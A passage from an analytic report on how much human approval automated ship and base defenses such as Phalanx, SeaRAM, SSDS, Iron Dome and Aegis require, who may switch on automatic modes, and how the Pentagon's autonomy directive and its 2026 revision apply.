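An operator who must approve the shot can take longer than this if they accept a closer intercept. RAM could launch 25 seconds after the slower attacker passed 9.1 km and still hit it at 0.8 km. For the faster attacker, the limit is about 6 seconds. Human approval is therefore reasonable against a single slow missile, although waiting until the last moment leaves no time for another shot.

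Mistakes are also harder to undo with RAM. Whitely describes the missile as "fire-and-forget", meaning that it guides itself once the ship has pointed it at the target. An operator can stop Phalanx between bursts, but may be unable to stop an engagement after a RAM launch. The area at risk is also larger. A circle with a radius of 5 km has about eleven times the area of one with a radius of 1.5 km, so it is likely to contain more friendly aircraft. Phalanx is also dangerous beyond its effective range, since its rounds can travel 5,500 m when the gun points up at 45°, according to NavWeaps.

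The original RAM combined a heat seeker with a receiver that homed on the attacking missile's radar, which incidentally gave some protection to aircraft that sent out no similar signal. Block I added a mode that relies on heat alone, and in 2001 engineers were working on changes that would let RAM attack helicopters, slow aircraft and boats. Each addition closed a gap in the defense but also let RAM hit more kinds of friendly craft by mistake.

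In heat-only mode, RAM "flies blind" between launch and the start of its search, according to *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration* (Thomas, Bailey and colleagues, 2001). It then scans an area in a circle or an oval for the target's heat. The ship's computer must set an area large enough to include the attacker even if the track is slightly wrong. In principle, a larger area is also more likely to include another heat source.

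### The Ship Self-Defense System

Phalanx and SeaRAM can each defend a ship alone, but a ship with several weapons needs a way to coordinate them. The Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) does this for carriers and amphibious ships. *Ship Self-Defense System Architecture* (Norcutt, 2001) describes the first production version, Mk 1, which the Navy installed on ships that carry Marines and their landing craft. Mk 1 connected radars, IFF equipment and a receiver that detects enemy radar signals to two RAM launchers and two Phalanx mounts. The tactical action officer, a weapons supervisor and a sensor supervisor each had a console.

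The Ship Self-Defense System Mk 2 extended the idea to carriers and newer amphibious ships. It draws on the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines ships' radar measurements into shared tracks, so one ship can defend itself using data from another ship's radar.

SSDS can recommend an engagement or carry it out. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a page of Navy training material, explains that SSDS shows operators a "recommend engage" display. In automatic mode, it fires the weapons, jams the attacker, launches decoys, or combines these measures. Norcutt reports that in a 1993 demonstration at sea, SSDS fully automatically engaged two targets almost simultaneously with RAM and Phalanx.

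SSDS engagement doctrine can be semi-automatic or automatic. Thomas and colleagues call automatic firing of missiles or guns "auto hardkill". They do not use the Aegis names Auto SM or Auto-Special, so the four Aegis settings may not have exact equivalents in SSDS.

#### How sure must the system be that a track is real?

An automatic system might fire at a false track, such as one from a coastline's echoes, that would only distract a person watching a screen. Thomas and colleagues report that the required average time between false engagements is much longer than the expected life of the combat system. SSDS therefore gives each track a quality score and fires automatically only after the score passes a threshold set in the engagement doctrine.

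The score starts from the rate at which the radar would produce false tracks in the same conditions:

starting score = log₁₀(1 ÷ expected false tracks per hour)

One false track per 1,000 hours gives a score of 3, and one per million hours (about 114 years) gives a score of 6.

Each new radar contact that fits the track raises the score, by an amount that depends on how likely a stray contact was to fit by chance. Let A be the size of the window in which the computer expects the next contact, G the size of the whole region, and N the number of contacts that the radar picks up in that region on each scan. Then:

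chance of a false match = 1 − (1 − A/G)^N

Suppose the window is one-thousandth of the region. The chance of a false match is then 2% with 20 contacts per scan and 18% with 200, as there might be near a rocky coast.

A simplified rule, in which each contact that fits the track adds −log₁₀(chance of a false match) to its score, gives a rough estimate of the delay. A track that starts at 3 and must reach 6 needs two more contacts in the quiet area and five in the cluttered one. One of the carrier's main radars scans each target every 4 seconds, so the delay is 8 seconds in the quiet area and 20 seconds in the cluttered one. In 20 seconds, a missile flying at 900 m/s covers 18 km of the 25 km between the horizon and the ship.

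The designers had several ways to shorten this delay:

- The system can start a track from a single contact if the radar measures a high inbound speed and a short time to impact.
- It can combine contacts from several radars, or pass the track to a fire control radar that updates much faster.
- When conditions allow, the doctrine can include a lower threshold for "quick reaction" automatic fire. Thomas and colleagues place it at the same level as the threshold for recommending an engagement to the operator.

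With the lower threshold, the ship can fire sooner but on weaker evidence that the object exists.

A high score is not evidence that an object is hostile. A friendly jet in clear weather may have an excellent score because several radars track it well, so SSDS relies on its identification rules and IFF to avoid firing on the jet.

#### The last IFF query

Before an engagement, SSDS can request another IFF query to give a friendly aircraft what Thomas and colleagues call "a last opportunity to respond". An aircraft may fail to answer because it is flying through a zone where radio signals fade. Queries sent in quick succession could all fall within that zone, so the system spaces them according to the target's path. The goal is at least three queries when there is time, with at least one sent while the aircraft is outside the zone.

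If each IFF query had an independent 10% chance of going unanswered, three in a row would fail only 0.1% of the time. Repeating the query does not help if the IFF equipment on the aircraft or the ship has failed. There may also be too little time for three queries when a fast missile is approaching.

*Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, another page of the Navy's training material, puts the time between first detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it at less than a minute. The RAM figures above are consistent with this. A 300 m/s missile takes 57 seconds to fly from a 25 km horizon to the 8 km point at which RAM should launch for its farthest intercept. At 900 m/s, the missile reaches the 14 km launch point in 12 seconds, so even the 8-second delay in the quiet area would leave a person only 4 seconds to object.

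The system at sea today may differ from the 2001 design. In its fiscal year 2022 report, DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, said the Navy was developing a new software version, Baseline 12, with major changes to engagement doctrine and to how the system schedules its weapons.

### Phalanx on land

In 2004 the US Army asked for a better defense against the rockets and mortar shells hitting its bases in Iraq. This led to a land-based Phalanx, and according to NavWeaps the first two systems arrived in Iraq in May 2005. Separate radars detect the incoming round and calculate where it came from. The system then warns people to take cover and authorizes the gun to fire.

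*Iron Shield mission forges Army, Navy bond* (Alperin, 2009), an Army news article about a base in Baghdad, reports that a mortar round "must be confirmed" before Phalanx fires. It describes a sergeant in the engagement operations center who used radar data to determine the type, speed and path of incoming rounds. The article does not make clear whether a person had to approve each shot or only checked the information the system acted on. RTX notes that on land, too, the Phalanx camera helps to identify and confirm threats.

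A mortar shell is easier to recognize by its motion than an anti-ship missile is. Gravity and air resistance largely determine an unpowered shell's curved path, while a helicopter can hover, turn or fly level. A computer is therefore less likely to mistake a helicopter for a shell than for a missile, but the helicopter could still fly into the line of fire.

NavWeaps lists a flight time of 3.69 seconds to 2,000 m for one type of round used by the land-based Phalanx. A helicopter at 60 m/s moves about 220 m in that time, so it could fly into the path of rounds that were fired when the air was clear. These rounds self-destruct if they miss, unlike the solid metal ones used on ships, and NavWeaps says they were chosen because of the risk to civilians and friendly forces. Self-destruction mainly protects people on the ground, because a round can still hit an aircraft before it explodes.

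Keeping aircraft out of the line of fire requires coordination with airspace controllers. The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022), which lists the land-based Phalanx among its current systems, describes airspace control as separating airspace users in time and space, a general principle for air defense units. Alperin's article mentions no specific safeguard for aircraft, such as a sector where the gun could not fire or a switch that air traffic controllers could use.

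An attack leaves little time for such a check. Suppose a mortar shell flies for 25 seconds. If the radars need 5 seconds to establish its path, the gun's rounds take up to 3.7 seconds to reach it, and they should hit it at least 3 seconds before impact, then about 13 seconds remain for a decision.

The table compares the systems using the assumptions above. The times at sea are for a single attacker at 300 m/s and at 900 m/s.

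| System and mode | What it automates | Who can stop it | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic | Every step from search to kill assessment | The operator, or the ship's command system in integrated operations | 18 s or 6 s from ranking to the first shot |
| Phalanx, manual | Every step except firing | The operator, by not firing | 7 s or 2 s to fire before the attacker comes within effective range, if the recommendation comes at 3.6 km |
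| SeaRAM, automatic | Search, threat evaluation and launch; the missile then guides itself | The operator, before launch | 4 s or none, for an intercept at full reach |
| SSDS, automatic doctrine | Combining tracks, choosing weapons, firing, jamming and launching decoys | The tactical action officer and the console operators | 57 s or 12 s from the horizon to a RAM launch, minus the time needed to build a reliable track |
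| Land-based Phalanx | Detection, warning, aiming and firing, with a confirmation step before firing | The crew of the engagement operations center | About 13 s of a 25-second mortar flight |

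## What does the operator decide in Iron Dome, and what does the computer decide?

Iron Dome's computer predicts where each incoming rocket will land and works out how to shoot it down. Soldiers who have operated the system say a person then decides whether to launch, but some writers on autonomous weapons say it can fire without anyone's approval.

An Iron Dome battery has a radar, a control center, and three or four launchers that each hold up to 20 small interceptor missiles called Tamirs, according to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a reference page from the Washington research institute CSIS. One battery can defend up to 150 square kilometers.

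### From detection to interception

The radar first measures the rocket's position and speed. An unguided rocket cannot steer, so once its motor burns out, the computer can calculate where it will fall. Ignoring air resistance and assuming flat ground:

time to impact = [climb speed + √(climb speed² + 2 × g × height)] ÷ g

distance to impact = forward speed × time to impact

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A rocket that is 1 km up, climbing at 200 m/s and moving forward at 250 m/s, will land 45 seconds later and 11.3 km farther on. If the radar's measurement of forward speed is off by 1%, the predicted impact point shifts by 113 m. Real software must also account for air resistance and wind. Tracking the rocket for longer improves the prediction but leaves less time to intercept it.

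The computer compares a rocket's predicted impact point with a map of defended areas. According to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, an undated trade report, the computer marks in red a rocket that threatens one of these areas and calculates more than 800 possible interceptions within a few seconds. It looks for the best match of rocket, interceptor and launcher while observing no-fire zones, limiting damage on the ground and avoiding friendly aircraft. Globes' *Iron Dome developer*, a November 2012 interview with the head of mPrest, which developed the control software, similarly describes the computer calculating hundreds of options within about a second, with a preference for intercepting high up and over open ground.

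The computer then displays its preferred plan and, according to Defense Update, prompts the operator for permission to launch. If the operator approves, firing begins immediately. The operator can also pick another suggested plan, or override the computer and choose a specific weapon. The battery's radar guides the Tamir until the missile's own seeker finds the rocket, and the warhead explodes close to the target.

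### What commanders choose in advance

Other people settle much of a firing plan before the operator sees it. Their most important choice is the map of defended areas. In *קרב ההגנה האקטיבית אתגרי המפקד*, an article in an Israeli military journal on the challenges missile defense poses for commanders, Shai, a former air defense commander, argues that a commander often has to decide what *not* to defend. Writing while Iron Dome was still in development, he cites a lecture in which Gadi Eizenkot, then head of Israel's Northern Command, said the system's main purpose was to protect military bases and headquarters, not civilians.

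The legal scholars Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016) describe a different policy, in which Iron Dome intercepts rockets over populated areas. The same computer could carry out either policy if given a different map.

Priorities can also change with the scale of a war. In Ynetnews' *Trigger fingers* (April 2017), Israel's air defense chief, Zvika Haimovich, said that his forces would not be able to protect everything in a war with Hezbollah, and that they would prioritize dense urban areas and important assets over open areas.

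How far a defended area extends past the last house also affects which rockets the battery engages. If the predicted impact point has a standard error of 100 m, a rocket predicted to land 150 m outside a town has about a 7% chance of landing inside it. Extending the defended area by 200 m would cover that rocket, but the battery would fire more interceptors at rockets that were going to hit fields.

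Another setting is the system's sensitivity, which the Israeli military had made very high before a false launch in 2018, according to *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018).

Someone must also decide how many interceptors to fire at each rocket, which Shai lists among the commander's dilemmas. Hayadan's *So far, considerable success rates have been recorded in intercepting the rockets* (2012) reports that Israel fired over 500 interceptors and brought down about 400 rockets in the November 2012 fighting. Israel fired two interceptors at some rockets, especially those aimed at central Israel. If each interceptor has an independent 90% chance of success, firing two at each rocket instead of one raises the chance of stopping all of seven rockets from 48% to 93%, but it also empties the launchers twice as fast.

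### What the crew decides before launch

*A Laws of War Review of Contemporary Land-Based Missile Defence System* (Block, 2017) cites an mPrest brochure that shows five people in the control center: an officer who follows the overall picture, two interception officers, a commander and a system officer. A real shift can be smaller. One night in February 2017, Lieutenant Dima Kisilov was on duty near Eilat with another soldier, a technician and two trainees when four rockets came from the Sinai Peninsula.

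Kisilov told Ynetnews that an officer has at most 15 seconds to decide about such a rocket. He had to judge whether the objects were really rockets, since the system also picks up birds and clouds, and whether they threatened Eilat or were part of the fighting inside Sinai. He checked with the technician, who was seeing slightly different data, and then decided to intercept. The whole event took 14 seconds. Because the computer had predicted the impact points, Kisilov was partly checking its work when he judged whether Eilat was in danger.

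In Israel Today's *Everything You Wanted Know About Israel's Iron Dome*, published after January 2019, an operator named Elisha gave other reasons for keeping a person in control. He said a child might be playing in a sandy area outside a city, where the radar would not pick them up. The example is weak, because an operator in a control trailer would not see the child either unless someone reported it.

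His point about ammunition is stronger. In a barrage, the crew has to save interceptors for the rockets heading for towns, and reloading takes minutes. A computer could ration interceptors too, but only by rules someone wrote before knowing how the attack would develop.

If the operator does nothing, the rocket gets through and may hit a town, while approving an unnecessary interception usually wastes a missile that costs $40,000 to $50,000, according to estimates CSIS cites. Falling debris can also hurt people, and a stray interceptor could endanger an aircraft, but most of Iron Dome's targets are unmanned. Operators therefore have good reason to approve when in doubt, and the approval step probably prevents fewer launches than it would on an Aegis ship, where an unknown track may be a friendly jet.

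### Does Iron Dome have an automatic mode?

David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, makes the most direct claim that Iron Dome can operate autonomously. He writes in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that it has a "completely autonomous defensive mode", but he gives this only a single sentence and does not explain who switches the mode on or whether Israel has used it.

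The legal literature contains similar statements. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg place Iron Dome in a class of defenses that can identify, track and engage targets "without human interference". Block writes that Iron Dome's designers gave it an "automated setting" because so many rockets can arrive without warning. But he also calls it "human-in-the-loop" technology, a term that normally means a person approves each shot.

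Kisilov, by contrast, told Ynetnews that "there's no such thing as auto-pilot". More recently, Captain M., a battery commander interviewed in 2024 for Ynetnews' *Hezbollah is improving day by day, and so are we*, said her crew identifies the targets and decides within seconds to intercept them "or let them fall according to policy".

| Account | Date | Closeness to the system | Who decides to fire |
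|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Update | Undated | Trade report on the control software | The operator approves the computer's plan |
| Richemond-Barak and Feinberg | 2016 | Legal scholars | The system can engage by itself |
| Kisilov, in Ynetnews | 2017 | Officer who ordered an interception | The officer on duty |
| Block | 2017 | Legal scholar who used manufacturers' brochures | The system, in an automated setting, though he also calls it "human-in-the-loop" |
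| Elisha, in Israel Today | After January 2019 | Serving operator | Always the soldiers |
| Deptula | 2023 | Retired US general | The system, in an autonomous mode |
| Captain M., in Ynetnews | 2024 | Battery commander in wartime | The crew, following policy |

Accounts from the people closest to the system agree, and they span at least seven years. They are good evidence that crews normally approve launches, but weaker evidence that no automatic mode exists. Soldiers describe the engagements they took part in, so Iron Dome could have an automatic mode that these crews left off, and a military has reasons not to reveal a mode it holds in reserve.

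Only Kisilov's remark about the auto-pilot and Israel Today's claim that soldiers *always* make the final decision directly contradict Deptula. The word "always" is the reporter's, not Elisha's, and the same article calls the Tamir heat-seeking, while CSIS lists a radar seeker. Shai wrote that operators must understand the system and be able to intervene in its decisions, which fits both a system whose decisions they can veto and one whose decisions they must approve.

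Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of autonomy. Iron Dome's computer selects the threatening rockets and plans the interceptions, so a scholar who defines autonomy by what selects the target may call the system autonomous even if a soldier approves the launch. On Noel Sharkey's five-level scale of human control, which Bode and Watts use, this would be the third level, in which a program selects the target and a person approves it.

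In normal practice, the operator probably approves the computer's plan before Iron Dome fires. An automatic mode is plausible but unconfirmed. It would not need much new technology, because the computer already chooses the plan before the operator sees it.

### How long does each approval take in a salvo?

In the 2014 Gaza war, about 800 of 4,500 rockets and mortar shells (18%) threatened populated areas, according to CSIS. If 40 rockets arrived evenly over 30 seconds, the same share would mean about seven threatening rockets, or one every 4.3 seconds.

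An officer can fall slightly behind and still approve every shot in time. If the officer takes the rockets one after another, then:

longest time per decision = (time between first and last rocket + time limit for each rocket) ÷ number of rockets

With Kisilov's limit of 15 seconds, this gives (25.7 + 15) ÷ 7, or 5.8 seconds. The limit can be much shorter. Haimovich said his forces had five seconds to decide before the false launch of 2018 (quoted in Zitun, *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*). The table uses both limits.

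| Situation | 15 s limit for each rocket | 5 s limit for each rocket |
|---|---|---|
| 7 threatening rockets over 30 s, one officer | 5.8 s per decision | 4.4 s |
| The same 7, shared between two officers | 10.2 s | 5.0 s |
| 7 threatening rockets at the same moment, one officer | 2.1 s | 0.7 s |
| All 40 rockets over 30 s, one officer, no filtering by the computer | 1.1 s | 0.9 s |

Under the longer limit, the computer's filtering gives the officer about five times as long for each decision. It also saves ammunition. Engaging seven rockets takes 7 to 14 interceptors, but firing two at each of the 40 would empty a fully loaded battery with four launchers.

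Kisilov dealt with four rockets in 14 seconds, treating them as one barrage. At that average of 3.5 seconds per rocket, one officer could keep up with seven rockets spread over 30 seconds but not with seven at once. Approving a group is much faster than approving each rocket separately, but the officer then relies more heavily on the computer's judgment of each one.

The 18% is an average over a whole war. Block reports that Iron Dome ignored 875 of 1,506 rockets in 2012, so up to 42% may have needed an interceptor. At that rate, 17 of the 40 would need one, leaving 2.5 seconds for each under the longer limit.

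A single salvo can leave an officer less time per rocket than the average. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg describe Hamas firing 10 to 15 rockets at a time at one location to overwhelm the system. In 2021 militants launched as many as 130 in a single attack, according to CEPA, a policy research center. If 18% of those, or about 23 rockets, threatened defended areas and arrived together, one officer would have about 0.7 seconds for each. Several batteries could share the work, but without group approval or automatic fire, some rockets would probably get through.

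### Heavy fire and drones since 2023

On August 25, 2024, Hezbollah fired what Captain M. called an "enormous number of missiles and drones" at northern Israel. She told Ynetnews that her crew worked quietly during the attack, each person focused on their own target. Her account suggests that the crew still handled targets individually under heavy fire, but it doesn't show that someone approved every launch.

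This division of work is harder to apply to drones because they can turn. The computer can extend a drone's current course, but it cannot calculate a fixed impact point as it does for an unguided rocket. The map of defended areas is therefore less useful for deciding which drones to ignore.

Some drones are also slow enough to give people more time. At 50 m/s, a drone takes more than three minutes to cover 10 km. The extra time helps only if radar detects the drone early, and Ynetnews reports that Hezbollah's short-range drones sometimes exploded without warning. Captain M. said new capabilities were improving the defense during the war, but it would not be 100% accurate. Israel's Ministry of Defense tested Iron Dome against rockets, cruise missiles and drones again in March 2025, using lessons from the war, according to its *Israel MOD Achieves Major Advancement in Iron Dome Defense System*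 (2025).

Ynetnews' *Iron Dome* reports that by November 2024 Hezbollah was combining projectiles of different ranges in one barrage, often with drones, to confuse the defenses. A crew facing such a barrage has to make some decisions within seconds while following other targets for minutes.

Choosing a weapon has also become more complicated. Israel used all four layers of its air defenses against Iran's attack of April 13, 2024, according to Reuters' *Israel’s Iron Dome*. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Iron Dome Receives Additional Upgrade* describes later tests in which engineers connected the Iron Beam laser weapon to Iron Dome's control system. With both weapons connected, a person or a rule has to choose between the laser and a Tamir interceptor.

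Between attacks, Israeli engineers can now revise some of the choices made in advance. In an interview with The Jerusalem Post during the 2026 war with Iran, Colonel L., the chief of staff of Israel's air defenses, said that analyzing a volley had taken days in the June 2025 war and now took minutes. About 25 people work on the analysis at a time, and their findings can affect the defense against the next volley. He was describing all the layers of defense, not only Iron Dome.

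CEPA argued in 2021 that system updates would come too slowly at the peak of a conflict. Colonel L.'s account of finding a fault in minutes weakens that argument, but correcting and testing the software could take longer. A hurried change could also introduce a new error, as it could in Aegis doctrine.

### C-Dome

C-Dome is the naval version of Iron Dome. Block reports that Israel's navy installed an Iron Dome battery on a moving vessel in 2016. C-Dome destroyed several airborne targets in a live-fire test in November 2017, according to CSIS. Hughes's *Born of necessity* reports that the navy also took part in 2021 tests of an upgraded Iron Dome against simulated advanced threats on land or at sea.

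If the ship is protecting a coastal town, the computer can compare impact points with a fixed map, as it does on land, but if the ship is protecting itself, the defended area moves with it. A ship sailing at 10 m/s travels 450 m during the 45-second flight of the rocket in the earlier example, so an unguided rocket aimed at the ship's position at launch would normally miss.

Guided missiles and drones are the greater danger to the ship because they can follow it. To decide which of them to engage, C-Dome presumably needs to test how they move, as Phalanx does. It also has little time, since a missile flying at 900 m/s would cover the 25 km from the horizon to the ship in about 28 seconds, and the Tamir interceptor needs some of that time to reach the missile.

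The tests do not show who approves a launch at sea. Practice in the land batteries is only a rough guide, because a ship's crew also has to coordinate the Tamir with the ship's other weapons.

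## Who may switch an automatic mode on?

On a US Aegis ship, only the captain may activate weapons doctrine, though the captain can delegate that authority in writing to the tactical action officer. Scharre's *Army of None* states this rule in a passage that draws on his interview with Captain Galluch. Galluch was well placed to know, but the account is from 2018 or earlier, and one interview can't show how closely every ship follows the rule.

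### From the review board to the watch

A doctrine review board, made up of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis, drafts the ship's statements before a deployment and recommends them to the captain. The captain's approval makes a statement available but does not activate it. At sea, the captain decides which statements to activate and when.

The restriction covers all weapons doctrine, including Semi-Auto, in which a sailor still has to press the fire button. Scharre does not explain why it is so broad. One possible reason is that a package can mix settings, so an officer who switches one on to speed up the crew's work might also switch on Auto-Special for some threats.

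Scharre mentions no password or lock on the button that activates a package. If there is none, only orders and discipline prevent an unauthorized officer from pressing it, though nothing would launch until someone also turned the fire inhibit key.

Delegation matters a great deal because captains have to sleep. Suppose the captain has delegated nothing, the watch needs 30 seconds to phone the captain's cabin and get a decision, and the launch takes another 10 seconds. Under the earlier assumptions (a 25 km horizon and a defending missile that averages 900 m/s), the ship would intercept a 300 m/s attacker about 10 km away. If the tactical action officer could act alone, the ship would intercept it nearly 17 km away. A 900 m/s attacker would hit the ship before the call ended.

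The delegation has to be in the ship's official orders, and its wording can matter as much as that of the doctrine statements. For example, an order might let the tactical action officer activate the saturation package only against three or more missiles. If two missiles appeared at 900 m/s, the officer would have no authority to activate it and would have to use Manual, which is too slow for even one shot given the times assumed earlier. An order with no threshold would avoid this problem, but it would also let the officer switch on Auto-Special because of a single false contact.

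Delegation also passes the decision to the tactical action officer, who is normally junior to the captain. Galluch had eighteen years of experience when he took command of USS Ramage, and Scharre treats this seniority as an important difference from the Army's Patriot crews of 2003. When the captain is asleep, the safeguard depends partly on the judgment the captain wrote down earlier and partly on the judgment of the less experienced officer who applies it.

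### What limits the captain's choice

Rules of engagement are orders from higher command about when military units may use force. US rules always allow a commander to defend the ship against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, which roughly means evidence that an attack is about to happen.

A doctrine statement tests speed, altitude, range, heading and identity, but it can't test directly for hostile intent. The captain has to judge in advance whether every track that meets those conditions would be a lawful target. In a war, that judgment is fairly easy for an object flying toward the ship at 290 m/s, five meters above the water, but much harder for an aircraft at medium altitude. The rules may call for a radio warning first, and Auto-Special would fire without one, so the captain has a reason to keep aircraft in Auto SM, in which someone can make the radio calls before approving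 the shot.

Air defense forces also work under weapons control orders, which set how much evidence a crew needs before it fires. The table gives the usual US meaning of each order and applies it to the invented rule from the Aegis example, under which the system fired at tracks labeled "unknown" or "hostile". Scharre does not describe how captains adapt their doctrine to these orders, so the last column is an inference.

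| Order | What the crew may fire at | Effect on the example rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything not identified as friendly | The captain can use it as written |
| Weapons tight | Only targets identified as hostile | The captain has to remove "unknown" |
| Weapons hold | Only targets that the crew must engage in self-defense or on a specific order | The captain has to switch it off, unless it counts as self-defense |

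Under weapons tight, the revised rule would prevent fire on both the friendly jet and the cruise missile, since both were labeled "unknown". But the right of self-defense applies under all three orders, so a captain could argue that firing under a rule limited to very low, fast, inbound objects is self-defense, even under weapons hold. The limits of that argument depend on the operation's rules of engagement, which are normally classified.

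In a carrier strike group, one officer, usually the captain of a cruiser, runs air defense for all the ships and can set the weapons control order for the whole group, so a ship's own captain may not be the one who chooses it. That officer can also divide the sky and the targets among the ships. Without that division, two destroyers with similar active rules might both fire at the same missile while another gets through.

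A new weapons order binds the crew at once, but the computer keeps applying its active rules until someone switches them off. If the air defense commander moves the group from weapons free to weapons tight because friendly jets are returning, every ship's crew has to find and switch off the rules that automatically engage "unknown" tracks. If a crew misses one, the ship is violating the order even though no one aboard chose to.

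### Who sets the mode of a Phalanx mount?

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that a Phalanx operator can "flip on the algorithm", putting the system into automatic mode, if too many missiles are about to hit the ship. In this description, he doesn't specify who may order the operator to do so.

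The captain is responsible for all of the ship's weapons, so the order to switch Phalanx to automatic probably comes from the captain or the tactical action officer, and the sailor at the panel carries it out. But Phalanx's modes are separate from Aegis doctrine statements, so Scharre's rule about written delegation may not apply. Some captains may give the watch more freedom with a gun that reaches a couple of kilometers than with missiles that can hit a distant airliner.

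Horowitz describes an operator who switches to automatic once there are too many missiles to handle. That works only if the missiles are slow or the ship detects them early. Against missiles flying at 900 m/s, the operator would have only the six seconds between ranking and the first shot to count the threats, decide there were too many and change the mode. A ship that expects fast missiles needs the gun in automatic beforehand, so the decision belongs in the captain's orders.

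### A lower rank in Israel

In Iron Dome, officers as junior as Lieutenant Kisilov and Captain M. appear to decide whether to fire, within a policy that more senior commanders have set. None of the Israeli accounts names the officer who could switch on a fully automatic mode, if Iron Dome has one.

The lower rank makes sense because a mistaken launch usually has far less serious consequences than it would on an Aegis ship. A battery also can't ask a senior officer about each rocket when it has 15 seconds or less to respond.

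### What the Pentagon's directive exempts

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, gives no officer the authority to switch on a weapon and leaves others to decide who may activate a particular mode. Horowitz told Schneider that the directive governs how the military develops and fields weapons, while other policy and the law of war govern decisions to use force. He slightly overstates the separation, because the directive also covers employment and requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons to follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement.

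Its main effect comes years earlier, through the two senior reviews that most autonomous weapons must pass. Each review requires the approval of the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a third official. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

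Ship and base defenses can skip this review. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, reprints the text with his own comments; he led the group that drafted the original version of 2012. The local defense exception has five conditions, and a weapon must meet all of them:

1. An operator supervises the weapon.
2. It selects and engages "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people.
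3. Its purpose is local defense.
4. It intercepts attempted attacks that are time-critical or that would saturate the defense.
5. It defends either a fixed installation with personnel or a platform, such as a ship, with personnel on board.

The second condition doesn't protect people inside a targeted aircraft or vehicle. Scharre lists both among the objects such weapons may target, so a jet counts as materiel even with a pilot inside. The fourth condition doesn't require a large attack, because a single fast missile can be time-critical.

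The exception widened in 2023. Under the 2012 text, the weapon had to be in the same place as the people it protected, so someone could walk over and shut it down if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text also permits networked defense, in which the weapon may be somewhere else. An operator can still supervise it remotely, but if the connection fails, there may be nobody close enough to shut it down by hand.

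A separate exception covers supervised weapons that defend crewless vehicles and vessels on operations. Scharre points out that this exception is not limited to local defense or to time-critical or saturation attacks. Even with no crew to protect, the Pentagon could therefore put Aegis on a crewless ship without senior approval.

Aegis cannot use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, because that covers only systems with no autonomous mode, and Auto-Special is an autonomous mode. It would have to rely on the local defense exception. A rule for firing at low missiles close to the ship or its carrier fits that exception well. An Auto-Special rule for a lone, slow aircraft 100 km away arguably does not, since the crew has plenty of time. But the exception depends on the use officials *intend* for the whole system, so a captain could activate such a rule without first needing a review in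 Washington. Only the rules of engagement and the captain's superiors could prevent this.

The Pentagon's purchasing rules are supposed to make officials record, before development and again before fielding, why a weapon qualifies for the exemption. All autonomous weapons, exempt or not, must complete their engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop or request the operator's input. An Aegis crew can meet the area requirement by setting a range limit in each doctrine rule.

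### The revision ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was September 3, but Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), published on September 16, still treated the 2023 text as in force. No replacement appears to have become public by early December.

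The memorandum also orders a yearly review, which puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes. According to a Small Wars Journal summary (2026), the review is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and "operational authorities". That could lead to firmer rules on who may activate them, though the summary gives no details.

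Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the speed of the rewrite. In his letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop quotes his warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire. He also feared that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting a host nation's people so that the host would expel US forces. The administration's reason for the update is that AI is changing quickly.

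Weakening the senior review would change little for ship and base defenses, because the local defense exception already exempts them from it. Weaker testing rules would matter more, since even exempt systems have to pass the ordinary tests.

Congress may also legislate. The Senate's annual defense bill would regulate autonomous weapons in some detail, while the House version would tell the Pentagon to update the directive and give the department more discretion, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House passed its bill in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212. By mid-November the full Senate had not taken up its bill, and committee staff were negotiating a compromise, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports. Both bills expire if Congress does not finish by January 3, 2027.

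The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a law that guarantees a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon fires. A missile at 900 m/s covers 4.5 km in that time, which is more than the range at which Phalanx opens fire. The proposal excludes time-critical defensive systems, so it would probably leave the automatic modes on ships as they are. It would also let operational commanders waive the five seconds for other weapons.

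### Gainey's call for faster drone defenses

In August 2025, Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command and the Pentagon's joint missile defense command, told a conference in Huntsville, Alabama, that drone swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm current defenses. According to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*, he said future defenses must be trustworthy enough to destroy drones and missiles without involving a human.

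That last part is the reporter's paraphrase. The article quotes Gainey as wanting a system that could identify a threat and then "auto-select the right interceptor", or a non-kinetic weapon such as a jammer. He added, "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to." A system can select an interceptor without being allowed to fire it. Iron Dome's computer already makes that selection, and by most accounts an officer still approves the launch. Gainey may well have meant automatic firing too, since "push the boundaries" would be a strong phrase for automatic selection, which Israel has used for years. According to Defense One, he also thought that adding sensors, intelligence and people mattered more than relying on autonomous weapons alone.

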